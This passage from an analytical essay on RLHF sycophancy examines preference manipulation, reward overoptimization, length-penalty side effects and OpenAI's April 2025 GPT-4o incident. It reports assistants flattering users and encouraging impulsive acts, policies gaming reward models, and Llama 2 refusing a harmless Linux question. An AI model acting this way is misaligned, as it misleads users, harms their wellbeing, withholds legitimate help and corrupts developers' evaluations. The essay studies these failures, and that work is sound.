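| When Bob judges the content | Total value |
|---|---|
| Before the first round | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
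| At the time of each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| After the last round | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is similar to judging afterwards, because raters compare finished answers. If an answer persuades or flatters the rater, it has already affected her judgment by the time she chooses. A single answer can do this, so the policy doesn't need to plan long-term.

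Judging a system by the preferences a person had at the start is also unsafe. If a therapy chatbot optimizes for what a patient initially wanted, and he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging them after he would have begun to doubt them. Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment gives the system a reason to change those preferences early, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

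For comparison labels, this means that v, the margin by which raters actually prefer an answer, can depend on the policy. Suppose 40% of a group of users prefer an assistant that agrees with them, and 60% do after a month with such an assistant. Labels from both dates can be accurate, but they imply opposite rewards. Developers who collect new labels to keep up with a changing policy would then be recording preferences that the previous policy helped create. They could not change β while holding the users' preferences fixed.

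No experiment described here has tested this whole loop. Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask whether three weeks of agreement made people more likely to choose a sycophantic assistant. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives further evidence that stated preferences are unstable. In its experiment, people failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the researcher had secretly swapped their preferences between texts.

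### Which changes are acceptable?

One objection is that all advice and education change people's preferences. A good literature teacher leaves students wanting to read books that used to bore them, and we don't call this manipulation. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence is sometimes the goal, as in tutoring or therapy. They also observe that Bob's example can seem harmless, or even desirable, with the same numbers but a different story. We therefore can't tell whether a preference change was acceptable just from the values before and after it.

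Some people also want agreement for reasons they can explain. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions about ChatGPT. Many users noticed the flattery and found it irritating, but some who were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought affirming answers. The researchers found the discussions by searching one forum for terms related to sycophancy, so the sample can't show how common either attitude is.

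Carroll and colleagues propose a strict test, which they call unambiguous desirability. A system passes if its behaviour is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because that goes against his original preferences. It would also rule out persuading a student to study if he objects now, even if he would be grateful later. They acknowledge that in some situations only doing nothing passes.

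A less strict test would be based on how the change happens. A change seems acceptable if the person would have agreed to it beforehand, knowing how the assistant would try to influence them, and still accepts it after learning how it came about. The assistant must also not rely on false claims or leave out facts that the person would consider important. A language tutor who gradually makes a student enjoy grammar can meet these conditions, but a chatbot that invents a feature to sell a television cannot. The reluctant student remains a hard case because he would refuse beforehand and approve afterwards.

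The sycophantic assistant in the study of people's own conflicts probably fails this test for many users. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that its answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Someone who wanted a fair view of the argument would have considered this important. But the assistant could pass the test for a lonely user who asks for encouragement, knows that it will take his side and is still glad of it a month later.

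## Which diagnostic questions still have definite answers

When an assistant endorses false claims, rater error and optimization may each account for the whole problem. The developer still has to decide what to change, and the three categories can still help with that decision.

### The case for keeping the categories

A developer can address rater preference by choosing different raters, rater error by changing the conditions in which they judge, and overoptimization by changing the optimization. With even a rough guess about the category, the developer can decide what to try first.

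Without such categories, people tend to blame RLHF as a whole. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that in 2023 Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused on ethical grounds to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Critics often blame such refusals on too much RLHF, but Lambert attributes them largely to an overly cautious period of development, when safety was one of the things developers could steer with RLHF. If he is right, RLHF itself was not at fault, and the remedy was to aim for less caution.

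Some failures clearly belong to one category. Lambert's examples of how overoptimized models sound include an answer that repeatedly says "Javascript". He explains that repeated rare tokens can score well because of artifacts in the reward model's training. No rater wants such an answer or mistakes it for a good one, so this failure is overoptimization. Showing the answer to a few raters would be enough to confirm that.

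Some rater judgments are also plainly errors. Suppose a rater prefers an answer that gives 17 × 24 as 398. When asked to check the multiplication, she gets 408 and withdraws her choice at once. She doesn't need to weigh competing values, and she would reach the same verdict if asked again next week.

Cases of rater preference alone are harder to find. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had ranked second on the voting site Chatbot Arena. Lambert says that the model on the site was a special version that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and that the released version later ranked far lower. Voters evidently liked something about the special version. But Lambert also says that users tend to prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy, and a voter who mistakes length for thoroughness has made an error.

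The categories work well as first guesses and for some extreme cases. To diagnose a failure further, a developer needs questions that have answers whether or not it fits a category.

### What a question has to specify

A question about a failure has a definite answer if it specifies the reference standard, the answers being examined, the change whose effect we want to know, and what is held fixed during that change. The question "What share of the failure was rater error?" specifies none of these.

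Each omission matters because the result depends on the kind of reflection that sets the standard, the answers raters see, and β.

In the example where training at β = 5 raised agreement with the false claim from 20% to 65.5%, the developer would do better to ask how much a specific change would reduce that agreement. If she replaced the labels with the choices of well-informed raters and retrained at β = 5 with the same starting model and prompts, agreement would be 45.5 percentage points lower. If she instead kept the labels and lowered β from 5 to 1, it would be 38.2 points lower. These two figures can add up to more than the original rise because each measures the effect of one change made alone, not a share of the rise.

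### Disagreement, reversal and optimization strength

Three questions are particularly useful for telling failures apart. Does the reward model disagree with a given panel of raters on a given set of answers? Does the panel reverse its verdict after learning a particular fact? Does the behaviour become more common as β increases, with the reward model held fixed?

The table applies them to three versions of the toast failure, with the original raters as the panel and the truth about the Great Wall as the fact.

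| What went wrong | Raters reject what the reward model favours | Raters switch after learning the fact | Endorsements spread as β grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy adds ten phrases of praise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raters believe the claim | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters want the line anyway | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns distinguish the failures, but the last does not. Optimization makes whatever the reward model scores highly more common, including things raters want. Finding that sycophancy increases with β therefore does not show that overoptimization is the cause.

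Failures can also combine. Raters may believe the claim about the Wall while the policy gushes about it. They reject the heavy praise, and once they learn the truth, they stop choosing even a modest endorsement. This failure fits no single category, but both answers are useful because they show that the developer needs labels on gushing toasts and raters who know the facts about the Wall.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent audit that compared a public reward model with a language model judge. The auditors rewrote answers to add a feature without changing their length, then scored them with both models. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the reward model's score but lowered the judge's, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

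The audit shows that the reward model disagrees with that judge on those answers. It does not show why, and the two features probably have different origins. Raters are unlikely to want triple spaces, but a made-up quotation could easily fool them. The auditors also caution that an optimized policy does not necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

When Liang and colleagues showed shoppers how their purchases had turned out, the shoppers lowered their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. This shows only that those people changed their verdict after getting that information. A developer who wants to know whether her training labels would change too has to give the missing information to the people who made them, or to people very like them, and ask again. If they don't change their answers, she has ruled out one false belief as the reason for their choice, but they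 may have missed something else.

For the β question, Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that used best-of-n selection with up to 32 answers. As n grew, sycophantic feedback on poems increased with one reward model and decreased with another. In this experiment, whether optimization causes sycophancy has a definite answer only for a particular reward model, and only at the optimization strengths tested, because agreement can fall at small β and rise steeply at larger β.

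If a behaviour is common before training and does not change with β, none of the three categories covers it, and the developer should look at the starting model instead.

Lambert also describes a test in which Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. Anthropic then optimized a policy against the first model and scored the policy with both. If the first model's score keeps rising while the second's does not, the policy has exploited something specific to the first model's labels or training run. If both scores rise, the policy may still be exploiting an error that both halves contain, such as a popular misconception.

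Lambert contrasts overoptimization with overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. He calls overoptimization a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem, because the reward model's score can improve even on held-out data while users become less satisfied. The distinction is useful, but the answer that repeats "Javascript" suggests that it is not absolute, because a reward model that overrates such an answer has generalized badly to text unlike anything the raters compared.

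### A length penalty with side effects

A developer may care less about what caused a failure than about which available fix reduces it, and with what trade-offs. An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues illustrates why developers need to consider the trade-offs.

Reward models often favour long answers, and a simple correction is to subtract a penalty for length. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each answer's reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They used four random seeds for each setting, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps each. The weight on the KL penalty was 0.02, equivalent to β = 50.

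The models then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For the trivia questions, they also had to state how likely each answer was to be correct.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
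| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty cut the average length by a sixth at λ = 8, as intended. But the model now answered only 41% of the trivia questions correctly while claiming to be 84% sure on average. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. Training without the penalty had no such effect, so the penalty caused the change.

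Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for when correcting one bias pushes the policy towards another feature that the reward model also overrates. They argue that a policy trained to be brief drops hedges because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

The explanation is plausible, but stated confidence rose by only four percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15. Most of the increase in the gap therefore comes from wrong answers, and dropping hedges doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. The experiment did not measure whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the change. The estimate of trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

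The result still shows that a correction can work on the feature it targets and do harm elsewhere. Halving the penalty to λ = 4 reduced the harm, but trivia accuracy was 52%, with an interval from 47% to 57%, which is no visible improvement over using no penalty.

A length penalty could also affect how often models agree with false claims. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A correction often needs an extra sentence, so a length penalty may favour an answer that leaves the false claim uncorrected. The Reddit result is only a correlation, though, and in the training experiment the penalty had no clear effect on how often models abandoned a correct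 answer when the user questioned it.

### Why scores on fixed test answers are not enough

The side effects appeared only when the researchers tested the trained policy. Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring whether its scores still depend on length and how often it picks the better answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such checks cannot always show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere.

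The proof uses a simple model in which three numbers, called length, confidence and accuracy, describe an answer. The reward model's score is the sum of the three, but only accuracy counts as quality. The developer corrects the bias by removing length from the sum. In the test set, the three numbers vary independently.

Now suppose the developer might apply the corrected reward model to any of four starting models. The answers of each have the same average and the same spread for every feature, and differ only in which features tend to occur together. Training then has an exact solution. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the correction lowers average length by β and changes each other feature by −β times its correlation with length. At β = 1, the results could be:

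| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test results are identical in every row because the test answers, their true accuracy and both versions of the reward model are the same. A developer who knew the true quality of every test answer still could not tell which outcome to expect. Adding features to the test, such as a set of sycophantic answers, would not help.

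In the paper's version, confidence falls in the two middle cases. The paper defines substitution as any change in an untargeted feature, even a decrease, which is broader than the ordinary idea of one bias replacing another. The table reverses the sign of one correlation so that confidence rises, and the proof still works.

Test scores can still be informative, even though the theorem shows that identical scores can hide different outcomes. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on fixed answers predicted the results of optimization fairly well. The proof also applies only when the test answers do not come from the starting model. If they do come from it, and the developer knows β, she can weight each answer by e^(β × reward) and estimate what the trained policy will do. With strong optimization, this estimate becomes unreliable because a handful of answers carry nearly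 all the weight.

Lamparth and colleagues tested an existing length correction on five reward models. Across all the answers in the test, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-n compares, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

The researchers used five reward models, with and without the correction, to pick the best of 64 answers. The corrected version's picks beat the uncorrected version's for two models, lost for two and roughly tied for the fifth, never more than 1.8 percentage points from an even split. A different correction, developed by some of the same researchers, improved the picks for four models and made them clearly worse for one.

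### What would be enough

The remedy is to train or select with both versions of the reward model and compare the results. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can classify the outcome correctly by measuring the change in true quality and in every feature that should not affect quality. This result is less surprising than the first, since those two measurements define the categories, but it is useful because it specifies what data to collect.

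They recommend using best-of-n selection or a short training run, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family. They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but affects training in the same way as halving β, and a developer could easily mistake that effect for a benefit of the correction.

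Another test is to apply only part of the correction. If a weaker correction improves quality, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer.

Developers must still choose a reference standard to stand in for true quality, which is usually unavailable. In the length experiment, the result depended on that choice, since multiple-choice accuracy showed no harm and trivia accuracy showed a lot. The list of features tested is also never complete. The researchers accept that even a thorough test supports only the claim that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

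They applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests on five reward models. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

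The published results usually don't show whether one of these methods removed a bias or replaced it with another. Some of the corrections may still have worked. The standard is new and strict, and some of the works had other aims.

### Why a successful fix does not identify the cause

Even when a developer measures everything she should and finds that a fix has eliminated the problem, the fix may not have removed the cause. In the toast example, lowering β reduces agreement with the false claim even if the whole reward gap comes from raters who believed it. If she inferred the cause from the fix, she would call this overoptimization and leave the labels unchanged.

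The opposite mistake is also possible. Choosing raters who are indifferent to praise would fix the toast that has ten phrases of praise, even though the original raters made no error.

A failed fix is equally ambiguous. If better-informed raters don't reduce sycophancy, the old raters' beliefs may not have been the problem, or the correction may have worked but the policy learned another way to please people.

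Testing an intervention shows only its effect under the test conditions. That is enough to choose between remedies if the developer has also measured the cost. To learn about the cause, she also needs to answer the questions about disagreement and reversal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known sycophancy failure in a commercial product suggests how many of these questions outsiders can answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

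OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

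Testing changes to a reward one at a time can give little warning of their combined effect. In an invented example, the original reward scores endorsements of a false claim 0.8 points below corrections, and each of two changes raises the endorsements' relative score by 0.5. If 20% of the starting model's answers endorse the claim and β = 5, training reduces that share to 0.5% with neither change and to 5% with either one alone. With both changes, endorsements score 0.2 points above corrections and their share rises to 40%.

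OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but those who raised specific concerns mentioned tone and style, not sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

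### Three diagnoses of one update

Published explanations of the incident fit all three categories. OpenAI's first, shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which points to what users wanted at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the update under a definition of sycophancy that includes exploiting quirks in human evaluators, which sounds more like rater error. Lambert presents it in a lecture on overoptimization. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move, and that here the thumbs signal overpowered the main rewards.

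Lambert's own account spans more than one category, because he also says that sycophancy grows when preference data overweights supportive and confident answers. He describes events with more certainty than OpenAI, which says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift.

### What the public record can settle

Outsiders can't determine which of these diagnoses is correct, or whether the question has an answer. They can settle some narrower questions.

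**Did users approve of the updated model?** Apparently they did in the tests before release, although OpenAI has published no figures. The tests followed half of what Lamparth and colleagues recommend, since users judged the trained model's own answers, but nobody was measuring the feature that changed, which is the other half. OpenAI's user tests also rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model optimized for thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

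**Did different standards disagree?** Yes, the testers had reservations that the users' aggregate ratings did not reflect, and OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy. The update was a failure by the guidelines from the start, even though it was an improvement by the users' immediate ratings.

**Did the update cause the change in behaviour?** It almost certainly did. The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI reports that the restored version gave more balanced answers. But restoring the old version reversed every change at once, so the rollback does not show that the thumbs signal was responsible. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that there is no evidence of a broad effect.

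**Which fixes were available, and what were their drawbacks?** OpenAI says that the new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. Nobody suggests that the old prompt had caused it, so here too we can't infer the cause from the fix. Restoring the earlier model was more thorough, but it took a day and presumably undid whatever the update had improved. OpenAI has published no measurements of either effect.

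**Did users reverse their verdict?** The record doesn't show whether they did. OpenAI mentions user feedback among the signals that led it to act over the weekend, but that feedback may have come from different people than those in the earlier tests. Nobody has reported asking users who gave a thumbs up whether they stood by it, so the claim that their approval was short-term is a reasonable guess.

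**Did sycophancy grow with β while the reward stayed fixed?** This is also unknown. The update changed the reward, and OpenAI has not released results for different amounts of training on the new reward. No published curve shows the decline in quality that strict overoptimization requires. The model may have become sycophantic early in training, because the combined reward favoured sycophancy from the first step.

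OpenAI could answer most of the open questions. It could retrain the model without the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes, then remove each of the others in turn. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight training runs. OpenAI could also test saved copies of the model from different points in training to find when the sycophancy appeared. To learn whether users would reverse their ratings, it could show them their own highly rated conversations a few weeks later and ask them to rate these again.

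OpenAI could change its release process without those answers. It added sycophancy to the evaluations a model must go through, and it committed to blocking a release over testers' concerns even when user tests look good. Both measures would have helped whichever diagnosis was right. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. This different reference standard should detect approval that users soon regret, but not cases where a user is still satisfied months later because the assistant has changed what he wants.
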